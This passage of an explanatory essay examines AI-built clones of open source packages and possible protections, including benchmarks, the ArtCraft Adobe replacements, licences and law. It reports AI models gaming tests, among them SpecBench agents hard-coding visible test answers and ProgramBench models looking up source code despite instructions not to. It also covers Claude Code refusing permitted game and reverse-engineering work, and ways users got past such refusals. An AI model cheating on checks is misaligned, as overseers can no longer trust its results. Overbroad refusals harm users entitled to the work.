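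But the measures in the last column of the table are mostly free. Companies can store copies of their dependencies and fix the version numbers, and so keep using code that thousands of other people have already tested. When faker.js disappeared, a group of developers took the last good version, as its licence allowed, and continued it under a slightly different name. Log4j, colors.js, faker.js and node-ipc all had permissive licences, so their users had no copyleft to escape. These incidents are a good reason to be careful with updates, which a company can do without buying a clone.

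Log4Shell is different because staying on an old version would have kept the flaw. The volunteers who maintain log4j published a fix in December 2021. People then found problems in the fixed version, and the volunteers issued three more releases before the end of the month. The owner of a clone with the same feature would have had to work out these fixes alone.

### A clean report from the scanner

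Nolan's promise that clones have no CVEs is likely to be true when they are delivered. Many security scanners check the name and version of each package in a product against lists of known flaws. A clone isn't on those lists, so the scanner finds nothing even if the code is flawed. If researchers later discover a flaw in the original, its users get a warning, but the clone's owner has to notice the news and check whether the clone has the same problem.

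A rewrite removes some flaws. If the original's programmer miscounted the length of a list, a new version written from a specification probably won't repeat that mistake, though it may contain others. Flaws in a feature's design, such as log4j's, are likely to survive.

A clone can also lose protections that the original's maintainers added over the years. Lodash has a function called defaultsDeep, which fills in missing settings from a set of defaults. In 2019 researchers showed that an attacker could use it to alter the object from which nearly all other JavaScript objects inherit, and so change how the whole program behaved. Lodash's developers added a check to prevent this. The function's documentation describes only how it fills in defaults at every level, so an agent working only from the documentation, as Malus says its reading agents do, would have no reason to mention the check.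 The writing agent might add it anyway, because the flaw is well known and appears in models' training data, but the customer couldn't count on that.

AI models still write a lot of insecure code. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos Grade Hype* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 real coding tasks that involved security flaws. The model's code worked in 59.8% of the tasks and passed the security tests in 19.0%, so most of the code that worked was still unsafe. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security tools. The tasks involved repairing existing projects rather than writing new ones, and the model has since had successors, so the figures can't give the failure rate for clones. They are still a good reason not to assume that new code is safe.

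The owner of a clone could ask an AI model to search it for flaws, which is cheap and increasingly effective. But people can do the same with the original, where one person's discovery leads to a fix for everyone.

### Games that match byte for byte

AI has made the most striking progress on software whose behaviour a computer can check automatically. An agent can write code, run it, compare the result with the original, and try again as often as its budget allows. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games use an unusually strict check. In what they call matching decompilation, they write source code and compile it with the tools the game's makers used. Each part is finished when the output matches the machine code on the disc or cartridge byte for byte.

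Reverse engineering even a medium-sized game used to take several people years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects and hosted tools for them, was closing because AI had made the work much easier. The site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, and that AI could speed up the work significantly with "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". Encounter had little reason to flatter AI, so the comment on its speed is more convincing.

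Encounter was less impressed by what many people did with it. Some took unfinished projects that others had written by hand, had AI complete them and contributed little back, which Encounter called "hostile forks". Others rushed to release "half-baked, barely-functional" ports (versions for another type of machine). VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also relays the site's complaint about "bad actors" who misuse open source reconstructions. By November some of these communities had given up, according to McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026).

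In matching decompilation, the agent works directly from the original's machine code and tries to reproduce it exactly, which is about as far from a clean room as possible. It shows how far AI can get when it has a perfect check. A Malus clone has no such check because its code is meant to be different, so the best available test is to compare its behaviour with the original's.

### Rebuilding command-line programs

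Command-line programs are the next easiest to check, because they mostly take text in and put text out. The research group Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR used 25 of them for MirrorCode, a test in which a model rebuilds a whole program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original any number of times, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the model has never seen.

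Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours. Epoch AI put the cost at $251 and estimated that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost between $8,000 and $68,000.

That model scored 56% overall, the best result at the time of The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

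Memorisation could have inflated these scores, because the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for this. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some where there were such signs, so memorisation can't explain all of the success.

A larger test had far worse results. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could rebuild 200 programs, given each finished program and its documentation. The programs ranged from small tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median length of 8,635 lines. No model passed all the hidden tests for any program. Opus 4.7, again the best, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

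The budgets explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues limited each run to six hours, and the runs with Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, a small fraction of what gotree cost. Malus charges $13.78 for lodash, which has roughly as many lines as gotree. Lodash may be easier to clone, since many of its functions are short and separate. But if a clone needed anything like $251 of computing, Malus would lose money on every order, so at its prices it probably can't afford much checking and correction.

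The scoring is also severe. A critic argues in *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* that nobody could get full marks when the tests are hidden. Yang and colleagues reply that the model can discover any behaviour by running the original, and their audit found no tests that used undocumented options. That answers the objection that the requirements are secret, but the model still has to guess which of countless possible inputs are worth trying. A company that replaces a dependency has much the same problem, because it rarely has a list of the quirks its own software relies on.

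Yang and colleagues also ran the test with internet access and told the models not to cheat. Three of the four models appeared to cheat on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code. These rates are rough because the AI models used as judges often disagreed. But a cloning service that gave its code-writing agent internet access could unintentionally end up with a copy of the original, and would then have to discard it or sell it as clean-room work.

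All these models are now out of date. Anthropic alone has released Opus 5.5 and the Fable models since Opus 4.7, and today's scores are probably higher. If progress continued at the rate Import AI described, models may soon be able to rebuild most of the MirrorCode programs. Doing so would still take hours, whereas the 90% claim was about seconds.

### What the tests miss

A test checks only one or a few of a practically unlimited number of inputs. One way to judge a set of tests is to measure how much of a program's code they run. For PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, the tests that Yang and colleagues generated ran 61.6% of the lines, and the PHP developers' own tests ran 64.6%. Each set misses more than a third of the code, and a clone could get all of that part wrong without failing a test. Even a line that runs may give a wrong answer that no test checks.

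Tests also tend to cover whatever is easy to check. Cmatrix is a small program that fills the screen with falling green characters. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a programmer who read ProgramBench's tests for it complains that most of them check the command options, and the few that involve the animation only check that something happened. A clone could therefore get an excellent score even if its animation was terrible.

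Results get worse when the agent can see the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. Each came with a specification and tests that checked one feature at a time. A second, hidden set of tests used the same features in combination. In a database, for example, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. They then measured the gap:

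gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

If a program met its specification, the gap between its pass rates on the visible and hidden tests would be about zero. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Code averaged between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. The worst gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, which means the agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

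Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score instead of the goal the score is supposed to measure. The term certainly fits one of their examples, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had stored the answers to the visible tests. Much of the rest could be unfinished work by an agent that built the features one by one and never got them to work together, though customers would have the same broken program either way.

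More capable models had smaller gaps, so this problem may shrink. For now, if a cloning service lets its writing agent practise on the original project's tests, the clone could pass them all and still fail in a real product. The service would do better to keep some tests back for a final check. Customers can also run their own software's tests with the clone installed, which at least covers the features they use.

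### ArtCraft's Adobe replacements

Graphical programs are much harder to check automatically because there is no single line of output to compare. In *SWE-Recreation*, Ding and Xiao (2026) propose a test in which an agent uses websites and mobile apps by looking at the screen and clicking, then rebuilds them. A second AI model has to operate the copy and judge whether it behaves correctly.

Brandon Thomas's ArtCraft is the best-known attempt to rebuild software of this kind. Its seven programs are meant to replace Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro, which together cover photographs, drawing, video, page layout and PDF files. According to Guadamuz, Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September, and the programs were in the news by the second week of October. If Thomas used that model from the start, the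 seven programs took about two weeks to build. It is not known how much of the work he did or directed himself, or how much it cost.

The programs were far from finished. Thomas called them "super early alpha" in a comment that Walled Culture quotes. He had projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe's programs within a month, then told programmers on Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). The project's roadmap put it at 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent time remaining. That is 96 to 171 days for one agent working around the clock, or five to nine days for twenty agents if the work divides evenly, which large software projects seldom do. The last features are also often the hardest to build.

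Reviewers found AI-coded clones of Adobe's programs partly usable. In *ArtCraft review*, Popular AI (2026) did real image editing in the Photoshop replacement, found the Illustrator one good enough for ordinary jobs, and reported that the PDF program handled everyday tasks. But the verdict for most professionals was "not yet", because the programs ran unevenly, lacked professional features and had trouble exchanging files with other software. Some tasks looked finished until the reviewers went beyond a simple demonstration. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* also reported "some big problems".

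Thomas's program has trouble with Photoshop files even though it uses the specification Adobe publishes for the format. Real files come from many versions of Photoshop and can contain things that a specification describes badly or leaves out. Adobe's developers have had decades of complaints to learn from.

These reviews date from October, and the programs have probably improved since. Thomas has also added replacements for office and engineering software. It is remarkable that a project a few weeks old produced anything good enough for ordinary work. The programs may already be enough for someone who only wants to crop photographs, but a design studio that exchanges files with clients would be taking a risk.

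### Whether users need the maintainers

Many developers would say that a project's code matters less than the people behind it, and that a clone copies only the code. The code results from those people reading bug reports, deciding which requests to refuse, and knowing why an odd-looking line has to stay. ArtCraft supports this view. Thomas could produce seven programs very quickly with AI, but in the comment where he promised full parity, he said he would need "lots of help", which an established open source project already has, and offered to pay stipends and bug bounties.

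AI agents are still not very good at maintaining software. A leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page covers 36 problems, with a total of 196 steps, in which an agent writes a program and then repeatedly extends it. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at about 70% of the steps, but only 14% to 16% under the strictest scoring. That scoring is a bit harsh, since one failed test fails the whole step. Even so, a company that expected AI to maintain its clones would need an engineer to check the work.

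One counterargument is that many users only want code that works, not a maintained project. Left-pad is an example, because the way to pad text doesn't change from year to year. JavaScript has had a built-in padding function since 2017, so a customer who ordered a left-pad clone today would be paying for something the language already does. Many companies also ignore updates to larger packages. Months after chardet's rewrite, more than a third of its downloads were still of the old version. Those users are managing with code that no longer changes, although they would still hear about a serious flaw in it.

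Nolan takes the reply further, telling Koebler in October, "It's becoming so easy to recreate the functionality that you want." If a clone costs $14, a company doesn't have to maintain it and can order another when the original improves or somebody finds a flaw. This would suit a small package with a simple interface. With a larger one, each new clone could differ from the last in dozens of small ways, and the company would have to test its products again every time.

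Ordering a new clone also works only while someone keeps improving the original. The customer would still depend on the maintainers for new features and for news of flaws, but would no longer send them useful bug reports or fixes. One customer doing this would make no difference to lodash. If most of its larger users did, its maintainers would have fewer bug reports and less reason to continue, and the next clone would copy an ageing package.

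## What could protect open source projects from cloning

When Nolan's character asked Ayrey's on stage what could stop him, Ayrey's character had no answer, but other people have suggested several protections. A licence could extend copyleft to AI models, and a contract could forbid AI rewriting. Maintainers could keep their tests private, legislators could change copyright, and AI companies could refuse to do the work. Some of these would make cloning slower or riskier, but none would reliably stop a determined company from cloning a public package.

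### Copyleft for AI models

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextual copyleft*, propose a licence called Contextual Copyleft AI, or CCAI. Ordinary copyleft passes from a program to works based on it, and CCAI would also pass to AI models trained on the program. Antipov (2026), in *Хватит халявы* ("No more freeloading"), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, explains the mechanism, which has four steps:

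1. A developer publishes code under CCAI.
2. A company trains a generative model on that code.
3. The model counts as a derivative work, so the company needs the developer's permission.
4. The licence gives permission only if the company discloses the model's architecture and training data.

Claudio Novelli, one of the researchers, complains that AI companies have benefited from open source code but "their resulting models are not really open", according to Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*. The researchers also want to discourage "open washing", where a company markets a closed model as open.

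The third step is the weak one, because if training is fair use, the company doesn't need permission and can ignore the licence's conditions. Shanklin and colleagues accept that CCAI works only if courts rule that training isn't fair use, and so far the decisions conflict. In *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation for the licensing organisation Creative Commons, Hollich (2026) lists *Bartz v. Anthropic* as a ruling that training is fair use and *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* as a ruling that it isn't. Neither settles the question for code, since *Bartz* was a trial court's decision about books and *ROSS* wasn't a generative AI case.

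A company might also avoid the conditions by not releasing its model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and AI, explains that a model trained on share-alike works would have to be shared on the same terms only "if it is shared at all". The leading AI companies run their best models on their own servers and sell access. The GPL similarly lets companies run modified software online without sharing the source code. The AGPL added a rule requiring them to offer that code to users, and copyleft for models would need a similar rule.

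Even if every court upheld CCAI, it would do little to prevent cloning. Its duties fall on the company that trains the model, and a clone with no protected code from the original would still be free of the original's licence. CCAI could even lead to more open models, which people could use for cloning. But CCAI would help a maintainer who suspected that a clone contained memorised code, because the disclosed training data would show whether the model was trained on the original.

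### Keeping code out of training

Another idea is to forbid training. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), a paper on academic publishing, suggests a "no train" extension to existing licences, but notes that enforcement is uncertain because outsiders can't see the training data. It also describes RSL, a system that puts licence terms in the files and web headers that AI companies' crawlers read automatically. RSL suits a publisher with its own website better than a maintainer on GitHub or npm, who doesn't control the site's crawler instructions.

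Model developers haven't always respected existing licences. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) looked at several popular code models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid copyleft code. StarCoder2's developers have since done the same. The paper also mentions a more aggressive proposal, data poisoning, in which programmers plant material in their code that harms any model trained on it. Model developers could filter out much of this material, and the project's own contributors would have to work around it.

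Creative Commons advises against using restrictive terms as a defence. Hollich warns that they can make a work less useful to people "while doing little to prevent AI usage".

Keeping a package out of training could make it easier to clone lawfully. A model not trained on lodash couldn't have memorised its code, but could still write a replacement from its documentation.

### Contracts that forbid AI rewriting

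A licence could also target cloning directly, for example by forbidding anyone to use the package, its documentation or its tests to have AI write a program that does the same job.

Such a licence wouldn't count as open source. Under Perens's Open Source Definition, a licence can't stop people from using a program in a particular field of work. The definition gives business and genetic research as examples, and the rule would surely cover AI development too. This matters in practice because many companies and Linux distributions accept only licences that meet the definition. When MongoDB switched to its own licence in 2018, Red Hat dropped the database from its version of Linux.

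An established copyleft project would also struggle to adopt the ban. The GPL doesn't let people add restrictions to other contributors' code, so everyone who owned part of the project would have to agree. Older versions would remain available on the old terms, and a cloning service could work from those.

Enforcing the ban would be difficult too. Nobody needs the copyright owner's permission to describe what a package does, so the ban would have to be in a contract, and people who install a package from npm don't normally sign anything. The *SAS* ruling would also limit such a contract in the EU. SAS won its contract claim in the United States, which suggests that a ban can still be useful against a known customer who agreed to it.

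AI companies have such bans in their own contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, forbid customers to build a competing product with its services or to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". Staff at xAI, a rival AI company, lost access to Claude in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor told them that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against its major competitors.

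Anthropic could enforce its terms without going to court because every request to Claude passes through its servers. A maintainer can't cut anyone off from code that is already public. Putting the package behind a login and a contract would give the maintainer some control, but most users would probably choose an alternative they could install with one command.

### Withholding tests and documentation

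Maintainers can make cloning harder without changing their licence by keeping their tests private. A cloning service that doesn't have the tests has to work out how the program should handle unusual input.

The code of SQLite, the small database built into most phones, is in the public domain, but its developers sell access to their most thorough tests, called TH3. The Open Source Definition is about the program's source code, so a project can probably keep its tests private and still call itself open source.

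Keeping tests private offers limited protection because a cloning service can run the original, record what it does and turn the results into tests. The tests that Yang and colleagues generated for PHP ran almost as much of its code as the developers' own tests did. Private tests haven't stopped the database company Turso from starting its own rewrite of SQLite in the programming language Rust. A project that hides its tests now also can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

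Keeping tests private would burden contributors most. Someone who fixes a bug in lodash can currently run the tests to see whether the fix has broken anything else. With private tests, they would have to submit the change and wait for a maintainer to test it. SQLite can manage this because its small team accepts very little outside code. In a project that relies on volunteers, private tests would make their work harder and only inconvenience a cloning service, which could write its own.

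Withholding documentation is a worse idea. It would hinder reading agents that rely on documentation, but also everyone trying to use the package. An agent that could read the source code could still write its own description. The maintainer would gain only a legal advantage, since a clone made by reading the source is easier to challenge in court.

### Changing the law

The most direct change would be a new legal right that stops others from using AI to rewrite a program and reproduce what it does, perhaps for a few years after its release. No legislature appears to be considering one. Patents can already cover a program's function, but they cost thousands of dollars, apply only to new inventions, and are unpopular with many open source developers.

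A right against AI rewriting would be hard to define. Most programmers now use AI for some of their work, so the law would have to specify how much AI use makes an ordinary competitor an unlawful cloner. The right would also protect closed software, which open source developers need to be able to imitate, as they did when they rebuilt the Unix tools. Adobe could afford many more lawsuits to enforce it than a volunteer who maintains a JavaScript package.

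Existing proposals are mostly about AI training. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* argues that training should not count as fair use. That change would remove the main legal obstacle to CCAI and give code owners something to bargain with, but it wouldn't prevent cloning by a company that had permission for its training data.

A California bill, A.B. 412, would make AI developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody could realistically comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Software companies can also register code without revealing it, so an AI developer may have no way to recognise it. Mullin expects the burden to favour the largest AI companies.

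Those are serious practical problems, though a developer could list the public code repositories in its training data much more easily than every photograph on the web. The bill would still do little for most maintainers because, according to Mullin, it covers registered works, and few maintainers register their code.

EFF opposes broader changes too. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) cautions against seeing the lawsuits over training as a fight between David and Goliath. That caution seems right for cloning too, because a law meant to help open source maintainers would also help the companies whose products those maintainers imitate.

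### Refusals by AI providers

AI companies can act faster than legislatures. Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began refusing to work on some games. A user called Chasm then published an instruction that Anthropic's servers were adding to the model's prompt. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the instruction, which users couldn't turn off, allowed original games and games in an existing genre but told the model, "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name.

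Anthropic's Addy Osmani confirmed the change on 30 October in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026). He wrote that, for Opus 5.5, Claude Code's prompt now had two extra sentences meant to stop the model from copying a particular game that belongs to somebody else, since Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property. He said original games should still work and invited people to contact him if Claude refused something that was theirs.

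The statement didn't mention reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that users had also met refusals over reverse engineering, but Anthropic confirmed only the rule about games. One of those users, the technology journalist Jarred Walton, was checking software he was developing himself. He got round the block by switching to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a Tom's Hardware passage quoted by Walled Culture.

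The rule also affected some people who had permission to copy a game. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own them. Claude reportedly continued with the work after the rule arrived, and refused only once the developer asked whether the rule applied. Anthropic's support bot said there were no exceptions, and the developer asked for a way to verify professionals. If this account is right, the instruction was unreliable as well as too broad.

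Anthropic soon softened the rule. By 5 November, Claude was offering to build an original game in the same genre when asked for a copy, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* (Tom's Hardware).

The published rule doesn't cover open source packages, and a similar rule for them would block a lot of legitimate work. Programmers recreate packages to move them to another language or to replace ones that nobody maintains. The MIT licence lets anyone copy lodash outright if they keep the credit, so it would be odd for Claude to refuse to write a new version.

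A cloning service could also hide what it was doing. The writing agent gets a specification, not a request to copy lodash. The function names might reveal which package is being copied, but the service could change them in the specification and restore them in the finished code with a simple script.

Walled Culture expects the large AI companies to restrict reverse engineering anyway, and users to keep finding workarounds. It argues that bans will push people towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company that made such a model can't later add an instruction against reverse engineering to its prompt. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, and cloning a package as small as left-pad doesn't require the newest model.

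Cloners could switch to a model that doesn't refuse. This is a strong objection to relying on refusals, especially against a business like Malus, which would have every reason to switch. Refusals may still discourage people who would clone a package on a whim but wouldn't set up another model to do it.

### Maintainers without legal control

Many open source projects hardly depend on their authors' legal control over the code, contrary to what all these defences assume. Lodash has a permissive licence, so companies could always put it in closed products without sharing anything back. SQLite's developers gave up copyright entirely, yet they have maintained the software since 2000 with money from companies that want support.

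On this view, a project lasts because someone pays for the work or enjoys it, other people help, and users trust the result. A clone has none of these, which is one reason it may be a poor replacement for a maintained project. Companies that want a package to stay maintained can pay its maintainers or let their own engineers fix bugs in it. This support doesn't prevent cloning, but it gives the maintainers a reason to continue if someone clones the package.

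A project's reputation is also easier to defend than its function. Trademark law can stop a rival from selling a clone under the project's name, no matter how the rival wrote the code. Informal pressure can matter too, as when Papermark's public accusation led Corgi to defend its code. Meeker thinks the chardet argument continued because it was "only partly about copyright" and also about what the open source community expects. But public criticism can't reach a company that quietly uses a clone on its own servers.

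The argument works less well for copyleft. The FSFE calls copyright a "foundational pillar" of the legal framework behind free software, and a project under the AGPL needs copyright to make companies share their changes. If customers could buy a clone instead of an exception to the AGPL, goodwill wouldn't replace the lost income. Funding is also uneven, which is what the maintainer of colors.js and faker.js was protesting.

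### Whether people are sharing less

If authors can't enforce their terms, some may stop publishing. In *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*, Wisniewski (2026) writes that the social contract behind open source has broken down, leaving "every incentive to not share my work". Wisniewski, who works in computer security, also values existing licences because courts have enforced them, giving authors power over what they create.

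Stronger licences wouldn't fix Wisniewski's other complaints, which are that AI helps attackers find flaws in public code and that maintainers have to sort through many useless AI-written contributions. The maintainers of cURL, for example, stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

There is some evidence that people are sharing less on the wider web. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, refer to an "already-measurable decrease" in how open and available online information is, and add that people are more likely to hold back the most valuable material. But they discuss online content in general, where publishers expected credit and visitors in return for letting search engines use their pages. Many open source maintainers never earned anything from visitors, so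 they may react differently.

For code, the evidence from 2026 is a few cases with different outcomes. Asahi Linux moved to a stricter licence but continued to publish, while Blanchard removed all conditions from chardet's licence. The game reverse-engineering site decomp.dev closed because of AI, which is the closest of the three to Wisniewski's prediction. But the projects it tracked were themselves rebuilding commercial games, so they are an unusual example of authors losing control of their code.

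Nobody appears to have counted how many projects have closed or changed their licence because of AI cloning. Package registries record the licence of each version, so a researcher could compare the number of licence changes since January 2026 with the number in earlier years and ask maintainers why they made them. The count would leave out programmers who decided never to publish their code, whom Wisniewski's argument is mainly about.
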